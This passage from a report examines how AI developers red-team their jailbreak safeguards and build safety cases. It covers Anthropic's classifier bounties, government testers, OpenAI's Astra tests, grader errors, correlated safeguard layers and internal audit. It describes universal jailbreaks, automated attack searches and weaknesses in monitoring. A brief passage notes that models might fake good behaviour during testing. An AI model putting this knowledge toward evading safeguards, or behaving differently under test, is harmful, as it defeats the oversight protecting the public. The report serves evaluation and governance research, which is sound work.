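The people who found the universal jailbreaks reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four against the separate classifiers and 100 hours on the one against the single classifier.

Volunteers in the bounty made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage design and found no universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The volunteers had therefore missed weaknesses that were already in the system.

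The production version has a similar bounty record. Volunteers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak and one serious break, which took 30 hours. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of the same kind of work, and experts might need less time.

The evidence that the newer designs are stronger is moderate. If the production version were as weak as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, but there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none, and about a one-in-three chance of seeing no universal jailbreaks. The evidence is firmer when the three newer designs are pooled, with 8 serious breaks in 993,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. If the systems were equally strong, a gap that large in the newer designs' favour would occur less than 5%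 of the time. These calculations assume that the attempts were independent and the rounds were alike, although Anthropic changed the prizes and the questions partway through.

The savings are much clearer. The production version costs about a thirtieth as much to run as the separate classifiers, and it refuses about one request in 2,000. Both figures matter for safety because a company under commercial pressure is more likely to keep a safeguard that is cheap and rarely annoys customers.

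A successful jailbreak can also leave the attacker with a much less capable model. Two attacks of a type that had worked against the separate classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces capability less.

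Bounties have since become routine. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced another, which Anthropic ran on an updated version before deploying it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is a standing offer for universal jailbreaks in deployed systems, and it also tests whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks. Outside bounty testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its June 2026 release without finding a universal bypass, according to Value the Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model*. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions, and that testing ran from April to July 2026.

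### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have their own experts attack developers' safeguards. Both have red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and both worked with OpenAI in 2025.

The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement. Some led to engineering fixes or to changes in policies and classifiers. OpenAI gave the testers non-public tools and design details, and set up special configurations in response to their findings. It then tested its improved monitoring against the universal jailbreaks the institute had discovered. Like any retest with known attacks, this provides little evidence of how well the monitoring handles new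 ones.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best single figure for progress. For certain kinds of malicious request, the institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Safeguards still vary between models, and the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

Progress has been uneven. In a later test, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The news site Digital Today reports that finding the jailbreak took them about six hours.

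Together with Anthropic's bounties, the 40-fold figure is good evidence that the best safeguards have become much harder to break, but no comparable evidence shows that any of them is unbreakable. Skilled testers have succeeded against every system so far, so a campaign that finds nothing was most likely too short or its testers weren't good enough.

### Volunteers and real attackers

Anthropic's volunteers had help that a criminal would lack. The company described the system's design to them and, for most of the first bounty, told them which answers had passed before letting them try again. Anthropic points out that in the public challenge a grader marked each answer immediately, whereas someone making a weapon could check the instructions only by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week of the challenge. In real use, it could investigate people who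 repeatedly triggered the classifiers and update them in response.

Other differences make a bounty that finds no successful jailbreak look more reassuring than it should. In the first bounty, Anthropic paid participants as soon as they got answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The total paid was about $20 per estimated hour. A government or a rich criminal group could offer specialists far more and keep their discoveries secret. A volunteer could also keep a jailbreak secret if someone else would pay more than $15,000 for it.

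The two-stage design allows the only direct comparison in this record, in which the outside experts beat a system that the volunteers had failed to beat. The hours spent on a bounty are probably a fair guide to the effort a lone attacker would need, though a poor one to what a well-funded team could do.

### OpenAI's tests of Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI published results from safeguard tests of Astra, the model it had classified as Critical in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was wider in biology, where refusals in the most severe category rose from 10.3% to 98.2%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

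These comparisons exaggerate Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. OpenAI expected the earlier models to do badly because it had used attack programs to write the prompts specifically to beat them. However, half of the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had held out of Astra's training. The tests left out the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in use, so many of the prompts that beat Astra alone might have failed against the full system.

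SecureBio, an outside tester, tested a safeguarded version of Astra with its own set of requests. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. SecureBio measured ordinary refusals rather than resistance to jailbreaks, so its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. They still suggest a more modest improvement than OpenAI's figures do.

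OpenAI also attacked the model and its safeguards together. It began with jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and none of the known cyber jailbreaks produced a qualifying exploit on its benchmark. Automated searches then found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them against new attacks when it published the results on the day of release. If it had stopped after repeating the old attacks, it would have reported no qualifying exploits for a system that still had serious flaws.

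The search was large, with one part using an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised chip), counting only the computing done by the model under attack. The attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot. This presumably made jailbreaks easier to find, so OpenAI's success doesn't show how long an outsider would need to find one.

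Four private red-teaming firms also attacked Astra and were told which layer had blocked them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the relevant tasks, but they may have found lesser ones. OpenAI describes the firms' access but not how many hours they worked, so this result is hard to compare with Anthropic's bounties. OpenAI values its long relationships with such firms because the testers get to know its systems, but it gives up some of the benefit of fresh attackers.

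OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model like Astra, and it doesn't claim that Astra is unbreakable. It aims to make finding these jailbreaks take considerable time and effort, and its tests can support a claim that it has done so.

### Errors in grading

Most of these results depend on automated graders, which score some answers too high and others too low. In Anthropic's first bounty, the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grader rather than the classifiers. Their answers would often have been much less useful to an attacker than the scores implied.

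Sharma and colleagues later ran a random tenth of the volunteers' queries on a model with neither safety training nor classifiers, and only about 16% succeeded. They think participants had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer counted as harmful. Safety training cut the success rate to 14%, and the two classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Because most of these queries failed even without safeguards, counting attempts can greatly overstate how hard a system has been tested.

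Graders can also miss real breaks. In the public challenge, the grader was a safety-trained model, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have received a different result if graded again, and it regraded two participants who had narrowly failed to finish.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured their grader's errors in a separate experiment. When they sent it the same answer twice, it changed its verdict 4.7% of the time on whether the attack had succeeded. A human judge then reviewed 618 answers, most of them hard cases, and the grader had caught only 69% of the successes that the judge found. Error rates like these hardly affect a comparison between 86% and 4.4%, but they matter a great deal when a whole campaign produces one serious break, because a single missed success could double the count.

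People also disagree about what counts as a break. Soon after Fable 5 came out, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the text had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already in public sources, Kovacs reports for SecurityWeek. Anthropic has since pointed out that the industry has no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak is, and it is working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Quartz (2026). The scale would score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, across how many areas, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. Until developers adopt such a scale, two companies may both report "no universal jailbreak" even though one result is weaker than the other.

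### Whether layers fail together

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, to "decorrelate" the two safeguards. Much of the value of layering safeguards depends on this decorrelation. If two layers each stop 90% of attacks, 1% of attacks get through both when the layers fail independently, compared with 10% when they fail on the same attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether safeguard layers fail independently. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, using a search program that adapted to each safeguard in turn. They then checked whether the same requests succeeded against different safeguards.

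The experiment shows neither that particular safeguards share a blind spot nor that they are independent. Excluding the strongest safeguard, which blocked nearly everything, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair was clearly above 0.62, the correlation between two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for 71% of the overlap between safeguards.

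Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the layers together. The strongest one, a separate model trained to recognise harmful content, let only 3% of attacks succeed by itself, and adding the other six made no measurable difference. Without it, the results were much worse:

| How the success rate against six layers was obtained | Rate |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate rates, as if failures were independent | 14% |
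| Counting requests that had beaten all six layers separately | 47% |
| Attacking the six layers together | 57% |

The first figure is so far off mainly because five of the six layers did almost nothing. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards and between 72% and 75% of the time against each of those five. Multiplying the rates counts the model's own refusals once for every layer. The second figure avoids that mistake but is still too low because the layers affect one another when they run together.

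The strongest layer was also less dependable than it had seemed. A different attack program succeeded against it 19% of the time instead of 3%, with about a thirtieth of the search effort. The seven layers together would have made the system much less useful to ordinary users, since they refused 83% of harmless requests in one test set. Testing each layer separately would have suggested a refusal rate of 60%.

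Commercial systems may do better. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested small, older models with single-message attacks, and most of their safeguards were weak to begin with. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's probe and a separate classifier disagreed about recorded attacks more often than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with the classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. They chose the best mix on the same attacks they used to measure its performance, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Volunteers attacked the combined layers directly in the production version, so their one serious break in 1,736 hours is better evidence of how well the layers work together.

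## Turning test results into an argument that risk is low

The volunteers who found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's older classifiers spent an average of 27 hours on each one. That much work might stop someone acting on impulse, but it would hardly delay someone prepared to spend a year on a weapon. To judge risk from red-team hours, a developer has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would persist and how much help they would get. In a safety case, the developer writes down these estimates and the reasoning that connects them.

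The developer starts with a top claim, for example that releasing the model will not raise a certain risk above a stated limit. It divides this claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing them until each is narrow enough to support directly with a test result, a company record or an expert's judgement.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a sub-claim lacks evidence, the case for release is incomplete, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

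### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the argument for a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause some kind of large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt to cause harm as a project lasting more than two weeks. The developer's safeguards include refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans, a jailbreak bounty and daily patches.

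The developer first measures how long the safeguards delay a capable attacker. Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need answered, and red-teamers try to get the answers. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. The developer then plots the number of requests each red-teamer has gotten answered against the hours spent. Banning accounts would interrupt the testing, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a separate team's estimate of the time needed to get a new account. The developer combines and extends the curves to get E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

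The next step is to add this delay to the time an attacker needs. A novice who makes Q requests a day to an unprotected model needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the added delay. In this calculation, safeguards reduce risk only by delaying attackers, some of whom give up before they get far enough to succeed.

The developer can then estimate the yearly risk:

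risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates the risk with no model, with the unprotected model and with the safeguarded model. The "uplift" is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model, and it has to stay below the limit.

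Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose 50 people a year make an attempt, and each has a 2% chance of success if they persist for long enough:

| | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Successful attacks per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 5% | 0.05 | |
| Unprotected model | 20 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Model with safeguards | 80 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.10 |

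The safeguards cut the added risk from about one successful attack every two years to one every ten. But experts guessed the share of attackers who would persist. If 25% of attackers, rather than 15%, kept going for 80 days, the added risk would double to one successful attack every five years, even with the same red-team results.

A universal jailbreak matters so much in this calculation because, once attackers have one, the delay stops growing with the number of requests. A jailbreak that takes 27 hours to find would add only three or four working days to the 20, so most attackers would persist. Novices might need much longer than Anthropic's volunteers to find one, but if someone published it, the delay would almost disappear and the added risk would return to about 0.55.

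Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, but think developers can choose versions that overstate the risk. The assumption that the number of attempts is the same with or without the AI model looks especially doubtful, because an AI model that makes an attack easier may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The calculation is probably most useful for showing which guesses matter most.

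### What a new jailbreak does to the argument

Many more people look for weaknesses after release than before, so the hypothetical developer makes three commitments. It will release the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It will keep red-teaming after release and let the testers search for, or even buy, jailbreaks that attackers could get. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer will correct the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

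A newly published universal jailbreak would affect the main sub-claims very differently:

| Sub-claim | Evidence in the example | Effect of the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds to the risk only by helping novices along one route | Experts' reading of capability tests | None |
| The test requests resemble what novices would ask | Expert assessment | Probably none |
| Red-teamers are more capable than novices and well motivated | Their credentials, pay and access | Weaker, if an outsider found what they had missed |
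| The tests do not understate the current risk | Expert assessment of the inputs and assumptions | Broken until the developer recalculates with the shorter delay |
| Risk would stay below the limit for a month even if the safeguards failed | A simulation | True at first, then false as attackers make progress |
| The developer corrects problems within a month | The developer's own policies | The top claim now depends on it |

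The top claim can therefore stay true for a while after a jailbreak. To find out how long, Clymer and colleagues simulated attackers starting at different times, then made all the safeguards fail at once. The risk rose as the attackers progressed, and in the example run it crossed the limit after three months, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time.

Both periods are placeholders. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response arbitrary, and the three months depend on the inputs they chose for the example. If the month begins when the developer notices the jailbreak, the developer must notice it within two months for the argument to hold, and an attacker has a strong incentive to keep it secret. The simulation also holds the rate of attempts constant, although a widely publicised jailbreak could encourage more of them. A one-month response would be too slow if a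 model could help someone cause harm within days, a case Clymer and colleagues leave to future work.

The developer's only evidence that it will act in time is its own policy. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release. Timed drills would be better evidence than the policy, and dated records of how quickly the developer fixed earlier jailbreaks would be better still.

Other sub-claims could fail without any jailbreak. The argument covers only novices, so it couldn't justify releasing a model that crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, where the concern includes teams with millions of dollars. It also requires the model to behave the same way in tests as in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing, but a developer would have to show this again for each new model.

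### Attacking the argument itself

A reader who follows every step still has to decide how much to believe the conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to make that judgement for an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious cyber harm. They used Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, in which the developer builds the positive case, searches for reasons it might be wrong, and then assesses the remaining doubt.

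To argue that risk is low, the developer has to judge how much each piece of evidence adds to the confidence people already had. If experts were 90% sure of a claim before a test and 92% sure afterwards, the test added very little, even though 92% is high. If they went from 30% to 92%, most of their confidence came from the test. A second piece of evidence adds most when, given the first, it would be surprising if the claim were false. Two red teams with the same methods therefore add less than two with different methods.

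Barrett and colleagues describe three kinds of defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a jailbreak found in one hour when the developer had claimed that finding one takes at least 100 hours. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the discovery that an automated grader missed a third of the successful attacks. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, even though the evidence is sound. For example, the company may have replaced the classifier since the testers attacked it.

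In one part of their example, the developer claims that it would take the model offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. This adds up to seven days only if no time is lost between steps, so Barrett and colleagues state that assumption as a separate claim, which reviewers can challenge. One defeater they give is that some past cyberattacks went undetected for many weeks. Another is that executives under pressure to keep the model online might ignore a shutdown procedure that had worked in a drill. The second defeater applies equally to the one-month promise in the misuse example.

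Until the developer resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. A developer who applied this method seriously would often not have a finished case by the planned release date.

Developers are badly placed to find the defeaters in their own arguments because they want the arguments to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning other people to find flaws, first colleagues who did not work on the case and then outsiders, such as testing organisations and government agencies. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence are supposed to offset each other. They cite an outside review that found a missile defence system was at risk of launching inadvertently, though this is a single anecdote. Reviewers who attack the argument could also notice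 that the list of test requests omits a whole route to harm, which red-teamers who attack only the model would probably miss.

Some doubts will remain, and someone has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues found this hard for new kinds of cyberattack. Their example relies on monitoring to detect unforeseen attacks, but the developer would need to know something about those attacks to judge how dangerous a gap in the monitoring is.

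### How doubts add up

Suppose the top claim requires four sub-claims to be true, and a reader is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81%. If they are always all true or all false together, the chance is 95%. However they are related, the chance is at least 80%, which is 100% minus the four 5% doubts.

The seven-day claim has seven components, so a reader would need to be 99.3% confident in each to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues consider that very hard to achieve. Their illustrative confidence levels for the components ranged from 60% to 90%. Overall confidence was about 17% when they multiplied these figures and zero when they added up the doubts about each component.

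The misuse example has eleven claims at its lowest level. If each had a 95% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all eleven hold would be 57%. This is the chance that the argument is sound, not the chance that the model is safe. The model might be safe for reasons the argument leaves out, and several of the claims are deliberately cautious, so one could be slightly wrong without the risk crossing the limit. Still, such an argument would give a company a weak basis for saying it had shown the risk to be low.

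Barrett and colleagues distrust precise figures of this kind. Many of the inputs are judgements about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable product. Claims that depend on the same staff and budget aren't independent. Careful authors also end up with lower figures than careless ones because they state more assumptions. Practitioners seem sceptical too. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of quantifying confidence, and only one had a positive view.

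To make the inputs more repeatable, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model play different experts and estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold. The estimates for seven of the defeaters fell between 62% and 73%, with little variation between runs. The method had done well on 100 general forecasting questions. But copies of one model can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is poor evidence that the estimates are right.

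Figures like these are more useful for comparing ways to repair the argument. In the seven-day example, refuting the objection about slow detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the one about shutdown would raise it only to 20%. Even if the individual percentages don't mean much, they suggest that the developer should work on detection first.

### Paper safety and confirmation bias

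Engineers in other industries have used safety cases for decades, sometimes with terrible results. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He later recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the manufacturers had written the aircraft's safety case without involving the crews and engineers who used the aircraft, few of whom knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks were still open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

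The review's executive summary, reproduced on Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case then became a paperwork exercise. *Probative Blindness*, a paper on safety work that has no safety value, uses the term "false assurance" for the unjustified confidence such work can produce. An AI company whose earlier models have caused no catastrophe could easily make the same assumption.

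Haddon-Cave nevertheless thinks that safety cases are "invaluable" when people use them properly. The review recommended renaming them "risk cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. It also said they should be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate the equipment. The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* statement (2009). Writing the case in-house will do less for AI companies, because the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case were too far from the aircraft's daily use, while AI developers already know their systems well. They also have a great deal to gain from a favourable conclusion.

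Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her objections in a 2014 engineering mailing list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that their reviewers have the same bias. Regulators would also need experts in every kind of argument that a company might use. She pointed out that Norway had about 100 staff overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She thought detailed rules based on past accidents work better and need fewer staff, and said that industries with excellent safety records, such as civil aviation, rely on them.

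Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate Britain's offshore oil industry, accepts in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the bias is a real problem. Wilkinson says this is why British and Australian regulators challenge each safety case so rigorously, and considers the Nimrod safety case badly flawed rather than typical. Wilkinson adds that detailed rules have a similar weakness, because someone has to show that following them makes a system safe.

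Neither side has much evidence. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor and the worry about confirmation bias as credible, even though they work in the field themselves. They think the useful question is whether alternatives do better. Leveson's alternative is not yet practical for advanced AI, because there is no long record of accidents on which to base detailed rules. But the point about regulators' resources is, if anything, stronger for AI. According to a figure cited by Barrett and colleagues, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States go to work for the government.

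People writing a safety case can more easily reduce confirmation bias if they search for ways the system may be unsafe, as Hawkins (2025) proposes in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. Leveson goes further. In one of her talks, as reported in Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she argues that engineers should use hazard analysis to set safety requirements during design and never to prove that a finished system is safe. AI developers can adopt much of this advice and still write a safety case, provided they start it early enough to change the system if a claim fails.

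### Who has to prove what

Some critics of AI evaluation say it puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. Outside testers look for dangerous abilities, and the company carries on unless they can demonstrate one. These testers often depend on the company for access, and the public may take their silence as a sign of safety. The critics argue that, while experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, companies should have to prove their work is safe before continuing.

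Defenders of evaluation reply that where the law doesn't require proof of safety, people who want restrictions have to persuade legislators, and test results help them do that. Regulators will also need reliable tests before they can enforce anything. Since 1962, drug makers in the United States have had to prove that a new drug is both safe and effective, but they do so because a regulator can refuse approval.

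Safety cases answer the critics only if someone outside the company can scrutinise and reject them. In the offshore regimes that Wilkinson describes, the company has to make the case and the regulator scrutinises it. An AI developer that writes a safety case under its own framework and then approves it has taken on the work of proving safety, but with no real risk that the case will be rejected.

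Even with such a regulator, people would disagree about how much proof is enough. Barrett and colleagues know of no standard for assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases. If a regulator demanded near-certainty, probably few developers could meet the demand, because doubts about each part of a safety case add up. The demand would then work much like a ban, which some critics would welcome. A developer that accepts a lower standard should state that standard before writing the case.

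### Recording a failure and its repair

After testers break a safeguard, a developer could repair it, retest it and write a new safety case that never mentions the failure. Readers would then have no way to judge how reliable the original testing was. A revised case should instead keep the defeater and show what happened to it. For Anthropic's production classifiers, an entry based on the company's published bounty results might look like this:

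| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim | Outsiders cannot find a universal jailbreak without very great effort |
| Defeater | Volunteers found four in the older classifiers, at an average of 27 hours each |
| Repair | A new design that checks questions and answers together and begins with a probe of the model's internal activity |
| New evidence | About 1,736 hours of attacks on the new design, with one serious break and no universal jailbreak |
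| Remaining doubt | The result is compatible with one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of similar work, and outside experts broke a related design that volunteers had not |

The developer then accounts for the remaining doubt in the risk estimate. In the misuse example, they would use the shorter, more cautious delay and check whether the risk was still below the limit.

Developers can make failures harder to overlook by deciding in advance what would count as one. The blog Safe Autonomy describes attaching a measurable indicator to each claim, so that a bad reading means the claim is false. An AI developer might track the shortest time any tester has taken to find a universal jailbreak. If that fell below the time stated in the safety case, the developer would have to withdraw the claim until it had new evidence.

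Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. The answer probably depends on how the failure was found. If the company's own red team found it and new attackers then failed to break the repair, the process worked, and readers have some reason to be more confident than before. If an outsider found it after the red team had reported success, the developer should also recheck every other claim that rests on that team's work.

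If the developer instead removes a defeater by weakening the claim, for example by allowing two months for a response rather than one, it should record the old claim next to the new one.

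## Review inside the company

A record of failures and repairs is useful only if someone reads it critically before the company acts on it. Colleagues can review it sooner than outsiders and with more information, because they can see a model's private reasoning, the logs of failed test rounds and the code of a repaired classifier on the day engineers finish it. That access may be part of the reason OpenAI's own testers broke Astra's safeguards even though four outside firms found no qualifying jailbreak.

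People inside the company can also stop a release or pause internal work, as OpenAI did with some of its work on Astra, while outside reviewers usually can't. But internal reviewers work for a business that makes money from releases, so the value of their approval depends on whom they answer to and what happens to them if they refuse.

### Builders, attackers and auditors

The engineers who build a safeguard know it best, but they tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. A separate team is more likely to try others. According to Google DeepMind's reports on the Gemini models, people outside the development team run the safety evaluations that inform release decisions, and they keep the prompts from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to pass. The same reasoning supports separating red-teamers from the engineers whose safeguards they attack.

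Anthropic plans to improve its internal red-teaming until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anyone with both sets of results could check whether Anthropic has met this target, and the comparison would help readers judge how much it means when the internal team finds nothing.

Auditors check whether everyone else did their job. If a red team reports a universal jailbreak, an auditor asks who heard about it and when, what the engineers changed, and whether the model went on sale before they finished. A red team can't easily answer those questions about its own managers. Auditors also need to be able to report problems without going through those managers, so in most large companies they report to the board.

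### Approval at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, sets out how the company approves a risk report. In-house experts assess the risks and write the draft. Other staff then criticise it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report with the criticisms, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release.

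The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors, normally receive the report and the criticisms only after that decision. However, both must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This extra check is sensible because a company can use that argument to justify releasing almost anything once a competitor has done something similar.

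Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and any outside reviewer needs its approval. It has less control over the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

The procedure has some weak points:

- Anthropic doesn't say who has to do the criticising or require them to be independent of the authors.
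- Risk reports appear every three to six months rather than with each release. A safeguard that fails and gets repaired between reports may not go through the same round of written criticism until the next one, although the company does publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.
- The Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, interprets it, proposes changes to it, approves releases under it and receives reports that someone has broken it. Someone with all those duties is poorly placed to act as an independent check on any of them.

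The July version also reduced the number of employees who see the full risk report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to receive it. Now at least 200 employees do, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but Anthropic also counts on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer employees can now do so.

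### Approval at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the main reviewer is a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. The group examines the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Anthropic also has executives decide first and lets directors step in later.

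Google DeepMind's framework is harder to compare because it doesn't name the body that decides. An outsider can't tell from it whether the people who approve a safety case also manage the product, or whether anyone above them would hear about an objection. The company may still have good internal rules on both points.

### An audit function that reports to the board

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes an arrangement that is standard in banks and listed companies. A chief audit executive would lead the function and report directly to the board, which would approve an audit plan based on where the risks are greatest. The auditors would be organisationally separate from both the product and safety teams, and their incentives would not depend on releases. Anyone who moved into auditing from a safety team would have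 to wait before auditing controls they had helped design.

The auditors could work at three levels. After a classifier fails, for example, they might ask:

| Level | Question | What this audit alone could miss | How quickly the answer goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the repaired classifier block harmful answers under attack? | Theft of the model's weights | Quickly, as attackers find new methods |
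| System | Would monitoring detect the next break, and could staff contain it? | How often jailbreaks succeed | More slowly |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the repair, with the right information? | A control that works only on paper | Slowest |

Gomez and colleagues use the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax to show why governance audits aren't enough. The company had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them.

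For each problem they find, auditors would record how serious it is, what it could lead to, what they recommend, how management responds, who is responsible for the fix and when it is due. In one invented example, the company had deleted conversation logs before investigators could work out what caused an incident. The auditors recommend keeping the logs of flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days, and assign the fix to the information security team with a deadline. They would close the finding only after seeing evidence that the team had made the change.

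Several of the checks that Gomez and colleagues list would make it harder to close a red-team finding too early. Auditors would read the unredacted red-team report and verify that the fix addresses the underlying weakness rather than the prompts the testers used. They would confirm cryptographically that the model on sale is the one that passed the tests. They would also search the minutes of the board and risk committee for any release that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern. These checks require much more than access to policies. Without interviews and incident records, auditors can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether staff use it.

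Hiring an outside firm to do the audits would make them look more independent, but the company would have to share its most sensitive information or limit what the auditors could see. Gomez and colleagues prefer to have an internal chief audit executive run the audits and bring in outside specialists where needed. The most sensitive material could then stay with internal staff.

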